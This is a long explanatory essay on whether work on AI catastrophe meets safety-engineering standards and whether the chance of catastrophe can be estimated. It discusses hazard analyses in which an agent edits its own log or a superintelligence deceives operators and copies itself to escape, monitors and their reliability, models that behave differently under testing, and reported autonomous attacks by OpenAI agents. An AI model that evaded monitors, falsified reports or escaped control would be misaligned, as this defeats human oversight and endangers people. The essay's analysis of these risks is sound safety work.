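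Someone other than the manager who wants the updates then has to approve the result, and must be free to refuse.

The log should be out of the agent's reach whether the agent misunderstood its instructions, was taken over by a hacker, or is pursuing a goal of its own. This analysis is safety engineering by any ordinary standard, and it covers some of the behaviour advocates have worried about for years.

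The analysis is also incomplete, as every such analysis is. An analyst who had never heard of an agent editing its log would have left out the last row. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model failed in new ways that the existing evaluations hadn't captured.

### The same steps for a superintelligence

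Advocates worry most about a superintelligence that escapes human control. The potential losses are easy to list, and include mass death and the permanent loss of control over the future. Defining the hazard takes more care, because VTT, a Finnish research centre, describes a hazard as a system state that designers can eliminate or control. The analyst therefore has to describe the machine and its operators rather than the resulting catastrophe. For example, the hazard could be that the machine is doing something its operators want to stop and they have no working means of stopping it.

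The system is hard to define because the companies want a superintelligence for almost any task, which gives the analyst no purpose as definite as "install updates at night".

Analysts can trace the causes of an AI catastrophe in more detail than a critic might expect. For example, an analyst can write that the operators fail to order a shutdown while the machine is copying itself to other computers, because it has given them a false report of what it is doing, and that they then cannot stop it. That sentence has all five parts that Rismani and colleagues ask for. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives two constraints from one hazard. The first requires safeguards to always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. The second requires the system to detect when they don't, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

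These constraints are sensible, but a designer can't build to them without knowing how to measure the capabilities and which safeguards are enough at each level. In the server example, a tester can take the agent's password and try to change the log. For a superintelligence, the tester would have to try every means of escape available to something much cleverer than the tester, and nobody can list them all. The specification therefore can't be completed at step four, so step five lacks a full set of requirements to verify, as well as a machine to test.

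In November, hours after Dario Amodei published his legislative proposals, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability limit. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that they would base the limits partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. They are also a very indirect guide to whether a model could get past its safeguards. The proposed criteria for crossing the first limit are more useful because they concern whether people can still monitor the model, which people can test on existing models.

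Step six doesn't need a specification, because an unfinished analysis is reason enough to refuse. Advocates can fairly use the gap at step four to argue that nobody should operate a superintelligence yet, but not to argue that one would probably kill everyone.

An engineer could come closer to meeting the standards of safety engineering by limiting what the machine does. A superintelligence that only wrote mathematical proofs, on a computer with no network connection, would have a definite job. A simple program could check the proofs, and the engineer could write requirements for that program and for the room housing the computer. But the companies are trying to build far more general systems.

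### Dobbe on safe models and safe systems

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who applied Leveson's lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), thinks the trouble with generality starts well before superintelligence. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first International AI Safety Report, he argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators, their instructions and the organisation around them, so nobody can build it into a model alone.

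In his view, AI researchers often mistake reliability for safety. A facial recognition system that never makes a mistake can help a government persecute people more efficiently. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet airlines use them safely because pilots get fresh measurements and train for surprises.

Dobbe also applies what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but software developers face no such limits, so they keep adding functions and patching the faults. Dobbe cites her view that the worst trouble comes when no one clearly understands a program's purpose or limits. He calls generative AI the epitome of this problem and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He suggests that simpler systems would be better in many safety-critical settings.

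That advice is good for a hospital or a power station but goes too far as a general verdict, since electricity is a general-purpose technology and engineers have made it fairly safe. They did so largely by setting standards for wiring and appliances and by fitting fuses, which limit the damage when something goes wrong. Restricting an agent's access limits damage in a somewhat similar way.

Dobbe's insistence on context also applies to accidents that happen before a model is deployed, such as the Hugging Face attack. The context of a training run includes staff, rules, computers and a boundary that the model shouldn't cross, and an engineer can analyse all of those.

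### Khlaaf on borrowed words

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, accuses AI companies of using her profession's terms without its methods. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she had already distinguished safety from "value alignment". She also discussed giving AI an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as dry motorways in daylight for a self-driving car.

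Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call the newer habit of treating alignment as safety "safety revisionism". Alignment concerns whether a system does what people intend, while safety concerns whether it hurts anyone, so a missile that works exactly as intended is aligned but still dangerous.

Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about safety cases. In established industries, a safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a defined environment. Google DeepMind's safety framework referred to a target "set based on a safety case". They object that this is backwards, because somebody must set the target before engineers can argue that a system meets it. They also object to claims that a model won't "undermine" safety measures or cause "catastrophe" when nobody has defined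 those words. "Red-teaming" has changed meaning as well. In cybersecurity it is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one, while AI companies use the term to mean probing a model for harmful answers.

Their larger question is who decides how safe is safe enough, and they take their answer from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. AI has no agreed limit, so in practice the companies choose their own.

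This is the most serious challenge to the advocates' "safety engineering" label, but it applies more to the companies than to campaigners such as Tegmark, who also wants outsiders to make the decision. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they dismiss worries about autonomous models as too speculative for a safety framework. OpenAI's agents have since misbehaved autonomously, so engineers now have a real case to examine.

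Some other specialists in safety cases draw a different lesson. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also find significant limitations in the safety cases that alignment researchers have written. But they work through their own example of a model that could help people make weapons of mass destruction and might only be pretending to share its makers' aims. They evidently think their profession's methods can help with at least some of the dangers advocates fear.

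### What the laboratories do

Most leading AI companies have a frontier safety policy, an idea that METR introduced in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. Under a typical policy, a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and promises to add safeguards, or to halt, if a model crosses a threshold.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. The full *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Risk also includes likelihood, but for that the company requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the danger, a standard an engineer couldn't test a safeguard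 against.

OpenAI also decided to track only dangers that meet five criteria, one of which is that the danger can be measured. So in 2025 it tracked hacking but put long-range autonomy and "undermining safeguards" in a lower category for further research. It is reasonable to focus on what can be measured, but in nuclear power, a severe hazard that nobody could measure would be a reason to increase safety margins rather than to put the hazard in a lower category.

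In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company said its new safeguards were tougher than the old ones. Even so, the process differs from aircraft certification, where a manufacturer cannot rewrite the standard while its aircraft is awaiting approval.

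*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain, in a safety case, why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

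OpenAI's guidelines for training are fairly specific. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists unalterable records of what agents did, attacks on the company's own sandboxes to find gaps, and checks on whether models know they are being tested. It also notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior people, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a run. Performance reviews for the managers responsible for a run would take into account its safety case and any incidents.

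OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases as a process the company has introduced. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. Seven weeks is very little time for safety cases to go from a guiding goal to a routine document, so Khlaaf would have good reason to ask what they contain.

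The table compares OpenAI's practices and proposals with their nearest equivalents in aviation and nuclear power.

| OpenAI's practice or proposal | Nearest equivalent | Would it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Several layers of protection, from sandboxes to monitoring | Defence in depth at a nuclear plant | Yes in principle, if the company shows that one cause can't defeat several layers |
| Records that nobody can alter | Flight recorder | Yes |
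| Automatic pause when nobody answers a serious alert | Automatic reactor shutdown | The design would, but the company would have to prove how reliably it works |
| Capability thresholds | Limits on the risk of an accident | No, because they describe what a model can do and not how much risk is tolerable |
| Vetoes for senior managers | A regulator's licence | No, because the people with the vetoes work for the company |
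| Outside assessors | Independent safety assessment | Partly, because their job is to assess and report, not to license |

The parts of work on AI catastrophe that would meet the standards of safety engineering are mostly equipment and procedures. The work would fall short mostly on who makes decisions and what standard they use.

Proving reliability would also take a lot of work. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a scale that engineers use for protective systems. At the lowest level, a system may fail up to once in every ten times somebody needs it, and at the highest no more than once in 10,000. Suppose OpenAI wanted to be 95 per cent confident that its monitor misses fewer than one dangerous action in 100. If the tests were independent of one another and resembled real use, it would need about 300 of them without a miss, because

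0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. A laboratory can run that many far more easily than a nuclear plant can rehearse 30,000 emergencies, but it is hard to make the tests resemble real use. A model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave differently in each, and a new model may differ so much from the last that the tests have to be repeated.

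In November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that monitors would notice the reasoning behind it. This is closer to a real safety case than a capability threshold is, because evidence could disprove each claim separately.

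The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence from their reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz calls the September guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants companies to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. Aviation has long collected similar reports of near misses.

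### Starting before the standards exist

Advocates can reply that every field of engineering began without standards. Dobbe himself writes that effective safety standards for a new technology have often taken many decades to mature. Starr had no accepted limits for nuclear risk to apply, because he was working out how to set them, and waiting for a recognised method would have delayed that work.

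Some of this work has begun. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, although a company can meet a management standard and still build something dangerous. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants international standards for what counts as good evidence of safety. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. The companies would have a conflict of interest in writing their own rules, but outsiders would at least have specific rules to criticise.

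The reply is a good defence of people who work on superintelligence with unfinished methods and admit that the methods are unfinished. They are doing the early part of a hazard analysis and can keep working on it. It is fair to call this "safety engineering" if they don't claim to have done the rest. The reply is a much weaker defence of a company that wants to operate a superintelligent system, because doing so with an incomplete analysis exposes other people to whatever the analysis missed.

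Someone has to create the power to refuse, but they can do so before standards are mature. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) commits OpenAI to working with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements. Later that month, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. Mowshowitz isn't sure the lawsuit has merit. A judge could at least ask to see the hazard analysis, though a judge is a poor substitute for a safety regulator.

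## Whether the chance of AI catastrophe can be estimated

A hazard analysis shows how a catastrophe could happen, but a government deciding how much to give up to prevent it also needs some idea of how likely it is. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. He added that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Both remarks may be right, but if nobody knows how to estimate the chance, it is unclear how much a government should rely on the 10 per cent figure.

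### Frequencies, models and judgement

People usually estimate a probability from past frequencies, a tested model or expert judgement. An insurer uses frequencies when it counts how many drivers of a certain age crashed last year. An astronomer uses a model based on the laws of motion to predict whether a comet will hit Jupiter. A doctor with a very unusual patient may have neither and can only give an opinion, which deserves more trust if her earlier opinions proved accurate.

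Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that none of these methods gives a probability of extinction by AI that a government should use. They do accept estimates for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the rare large ones. This is possible because size and frequency are related in a purely physical system.

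The chance of AI catastrophe can't be estimated from past frequencies because nobody knows which events to count. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligence or to lose control of it. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a tiny risk, but only for current technology.

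Some people have built models to estimate the risk, but none has been tested. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry for an essay competition, Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 per cent. He mainly argued that averages mislead when estimates of each step range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 99 per cent. The average risk is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. But in seven of the eight equally likely combinations, at least one step has a 1 per cent chance, so the overall risk is below 1 per cent.

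Bates prefers to stress that the risk is probably small. A government that must decide once, without knowing which case it is in, should still use the average if it wants to minimise expected harm. Either way, the result depends on untested inputs.

The remaining way to estimate the chance is to rely on people's judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Few people changed their minds, although the institute paid them for persuading others.

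### Why a good record may not help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell whose estimates of rare disasters to trust from their past predictions. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster could still have a good record, but would put a one-in-a-million risk at one in a hundred, overstating it ten-thousandfold.

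Two forecasters who disagree only about very improbable events would get nearly the same score, because those events almost never happen. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent confident that the better forecaster would score higher. The same rule penalises underestimates severely, and a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to report the higher end of a range.

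They suspect that people also overestimate AI risk for social reasons. Many researchers enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, and stating a high probability of AI catastrophe, or p(doom), can show commitment to the cause. They acknowledge that people may have reasons to underestimate the risk too, but find those reasons less persuasive and leave them out. In their view, people who want to restrict everyone else's freedom have to justify their numbers.

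Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that stating beliefs as probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who is usually right about AI progress. That is true of progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can usefully forecast, but it doesn't address their argument about extinction.

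*Big bang, low bar* replies that officials often have to rely on experts' rough, contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. It cites the Challenger launch, where it says engineers had no large statistical trials. This understates their evidence, since they could start from the failure rate of earlier solid-fuel rockets, and nobody has such a rate for superintelligence. But the general point is sound, because a government can't wait to decide until the evidence is good.

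Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate the existential risk from AI, yet they confidently claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. One reader replied by asking whether the uncertainty also counts against their own position. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but wanted policies that also help if the risk is high.

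Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of these figures can be relied on much. Their argument is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between 3 and 10 per cent, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, because not knowing whether a risk is 0.01 or 10 per cent is very different from knowing that it is 0.01 per cent.

### What the newest surveys found

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, published its latest survey of AI researchers in September 2026. The project's notice, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, lists earlier rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the new round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10 per cent answered, and the project analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account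 of the results.

The best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

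The median rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent, but this does not necessarily mean that researchers' fear doubled. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few of them change their answers. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, had already put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

The answers are also older than they look, since AI Impacts collected them in December 2024, long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Portfolio adds that the sample probably has too few people from the leading companies, because they now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew it from.

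Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the 2023 round after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. But the wording of the questions would affect the answers even with a perfect sample. Researchers in the latest round put the date with even odds at 2042 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and at 2098 for people being able to automate every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes an even larger gap in the 2023 round. If similar questions can produce answers 56 years apart, a median of 10 per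 cent is a very rough figure.

In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a different outcome, an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Insider.gr reports that Bloomberg considers this polling the best attempt it knows of to forecast AI. Bloomberg itself said that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that it "probably" will not, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

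An AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of the population would kill about 800 million people but leave the rest alive, so the chance of one is different from the chance of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 at 12 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13 per cent. Each figure is at least four times the same group's estimate for extinction.

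Superforecasters don't seem to be cautious in all their forecasts about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. A person can expect AI to improve quickly and still doubt that it will kill everyone.

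In late 2025, another group of 272 experts gave answers that sound much more alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, with "catastrophic" including a financial loss of more than $100 billion. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. That is not the chance of an AI apocalypse, because a large enough financial loss would count.

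The choice of respondents can matter as much as the definition. When organisers asked the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk almost the same question as AI Impacts had used, the median answer fell between 40 and 60 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes this partly to self-selection, since people who go to such events are often already worried. It also notes that the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

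Asking more respondents doesn't improve an estimate if they all repeat the same source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the question, and their typical answer matched the researchers' median. According to the paper, the models were probably repeating published surveys of experts.

### What a p(doom) figure measures

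A p(doom) figure measures how strongly a person believes that AI will cause a catastrophe. Betting odds also express belief, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. A p(doom) figure doesn't measure a property of AI the way a failure rate measures a property of a valve. Different people's figures are also hard to compare, because people rarely mean the same event by "doom".

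*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some recent estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50 per cent, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The table lists these with other estimates.

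| Who | Outcome | By when | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | No date | None stated | Median 10% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | No date | "Unimpeded" | Median 40–60% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Death of all humans | Within ten years | None stated | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction | No date | None stated | About 50% |
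| Marcus Williams, 2026 | Extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | None stated | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | None stated | Median 0.38% |

The missing conditions matter a great deal for policy. Suppose someone thinks AI would have a 40 per cent chance of killing everyone if governments did nothing, but gives an estimate of 5 per cent because they expect governments to act. A critic might quote the 5 per cent as a reason for governments to do less, even though it depends on their acting. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor argued that astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it, but that an estimate of AI risk cannot leave out human action, because people build AI and usually try to make it do what they want.

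Even a figure with a clear meaning can mislead. Lina Khan, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent, but passengers would refuse to fly on an aircraft with the same chance of crashing.

Sometimes a published percentage isn't the probability of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23 per cent. An expert could give that answer and still be certain that progress won't be rapid. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported the figure as the probability of the scenario and later corrected it.

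### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to include one kind of doubt that most estimates leave out. If a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

*P*(X) = *P*(X | A) × *P*(A) + *P*(X | not A) × *P*(not A)

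The first part is the report's estimate multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second part is the chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens.

Suppose the argument has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument.

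Ord and colleagues developed this argument for particle colliders, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Physicists make mistakes much more often than that, so an outsider can learn little from the figure except that he was very sure. His written work with Steven Giddings is more reassuring because it gives several arguments, in case one is wrong. They argued that such black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if a dangerous kind could exist, cosmic rays would already have produced it and it would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

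The same sum applies to a reassuring argument about AI. Imagine that a company's safety case puts the chance of a model escaping control and causing a catastrophe at one in a million. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the case is unsound, and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is, then

0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

That is one in 2,000, about 500 times the company's figure. Making the safety case more precise would hardly change this, but an independent second safeguard might.

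The formula works in the other direction for an alarming argument. If extinction is 95 per cent likely when the argument is sound and 2 per cent likely when it is unsound, the overall estimate depends mostly on how far one trusts the argument.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Calculation | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 | 86% |
| 50% | 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 | 49% |
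| 10% | 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 | 11% |
| 1% | 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 | 3% |

Advocates who are 95 per cent sure of extinction often seem to have estimated only how likely it is if their argument is sound, without allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong. Few chains of reasoning about a machine nobody has built deserve 90 per cent confidence. But a critic who puts the overall risk below 1 per cent must give the argument less than about one chance in a hundred of being sound, and must also think that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone in some other way.

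The formula doesn't supply any of these inputs. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how likely disaster is if a safety argument is flawed, and Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that the answer is still a guess. But people can at least argue about each input separately. For example, Steven Pinker and Eliezer Yudkowsky could each state how likely they think the other's argument is to be sound.

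### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Physicists faced a similar question in the summer of 1942. At a meeting in Berkeley led by Robert Oppenheimer, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe checked Teller's calculation and soon found that it rested on unjustified assumptions.

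Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case against ignition of the atmosphere in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, Trinity. They compared the rate at which fusion would add energy to the air with the rate at which the air would lose energy by radiation. Even at the most dangerous temperature, and with what they called extravagant assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. The bombs of the time also couldn't heat enough air to that temperature. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable".

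This was a margin of safety rather than a probability. The famous probability comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the project's Chicago laboratory. She wrote that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculation gave slightly less. Bethe rejected the story in 1976, saying that ignition was impossible and not a matter of probabilities. Nobody has produced a wartime document containing the calculation, and the figure may well be a misunderstanding.

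In May 2025 Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. He told the Guardian that it wasn't enough for companies to say they felt good about it. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would have the will to agree on safety rules. The newspaper gave Compton's odds as one in three million, which is one-ninth of the figure in Buck's article.

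Tegmark had made his own calculation, which put the danger at about 90 per cent. In a paper with Engels, Baek and Kantamneni, three MIT students, he studied whether weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones in four games, including the party game Mafia and a contest over hidden flaws in computer code. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. When the supervised system was 400 points stronger, a gap at which the better chess player can expect about 91 per cent of the points, supervision succeeded in roughly 9 to 52 per cent of cases, depending on the game. The result is useful evidence about one way of supervising AI, but playing these games is very different from supervising a superintelligence, and a company could use other safeguards as well.

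The physicists had a much easier problem because they knew which reaction they were worried about and could compare two quantities, using a theory that experiments had tested in other settings. AI companies have no equivalent. If governments demanded a percentage from them, each company would probably produce a guess that looked more precise than it was. Tegmark's demand would be more useful if it required companies to publish the reasoning and calculations behind their estimates, including the assumptions that would have to fail for people to lose control.

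The history also shows why even a confident physicist may need the second half of the formula. When Bethe said that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, he meant that *P*(X | A) was zero, which leaves open whether the argument was sound. He was right, but in the 1954 Castle Bravo test, a hydrogen bomb designed at Los Alamos released the energy of 15 megatons of TNT. Its designers had expected 4 to 8, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

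### The record of past alarms

Critics sometimes skip these calculations and point out that people have often predicted disasters that never came. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but they didn't. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, because it feared misuse. It released the full version that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

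Warnings that proved false show that informed, sincere people can exaggerate a danger. To estimate a probability from them, a critic would need a list of all serious warnings, including those that came true, and a way to count warnings that people acted on. For example, programmers spent years repairing computer systems before the year 2000, and little went wrong when the date changed. The repairs were part of the reason, but some countries that did much less also had few problems.

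In a 2013 chapter in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined alleged false alarms about health and the environment more systematically. They found 88 cases that critics had cited and judged only four to be genuine false alarms, in which governments had regulated something that turned out to be harmless or acted against a threat that never appeared. In many of the others, the risk was real, the evidence was still unsettled, or governments had never regulated at all.

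One of the four was the American response to swine flu in 1976. After an outbreak at an army base, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never arrived, and the vaccine probably gave several hundred of them a paralysing nerve disorder. Another was saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. Researchers later found that the mechanism doesn't apply to people.

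The review is good evidence against the view that most well-known environmental scares were baseless. It doesn't show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false, because Hansen and Tickner started from cases that critics had chosen, and their definition of a false alarm excluded baseless scares that led to no regulation. Most of their cases also concerned chemicals, medicines and diseases, for which scientists could collect evidence of harm. So the review gives no base rate for warnings about superintelligence.

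Counting false alarms has a further problem when the warnings are about extinction, because nobody would be alive to record one that came true. If 1,000 planets each received ten such warnings, and each warning had a 10 per cent chance of being right, about 350 planets would survive on average. Historians on those planets could truthfully write that all ten warnings were false alarms, and so could historians on planets where the warnings had been baseless. A perfect record of false alarms is therefore much less reassuring than it seems.

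Humanity's survival so far may still be slightly reassuring, because planets are more likely to survive if such warnings are baseless. Philosophers disagree about whether people can use their own existence as evidence like this. The same problem arose in physics, where one argument for the safety of colliders was that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. In 2005 Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival was poor evidence, since nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and still concluded that the risk from accelerators was less than one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues observe that one collider had by then been running for five years on a safety report that did not account for this problem.

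This argument applies only to warnings of extinction. The famine Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of survivors who could confirm it, and an advocate who predicts that AI will kill a billion people by a certain date can't blame a failed prediction on the absence of witnesses. Ord and colleagues suggest testing an estimate of a huge disaster against the smaller, more common disasters that the same reasoning predicts. Advocates who expect AI to escape control, and their critics, could each predict how many attacks like the one on Hugging Face will occur in the next two years and how serious the worst will be.
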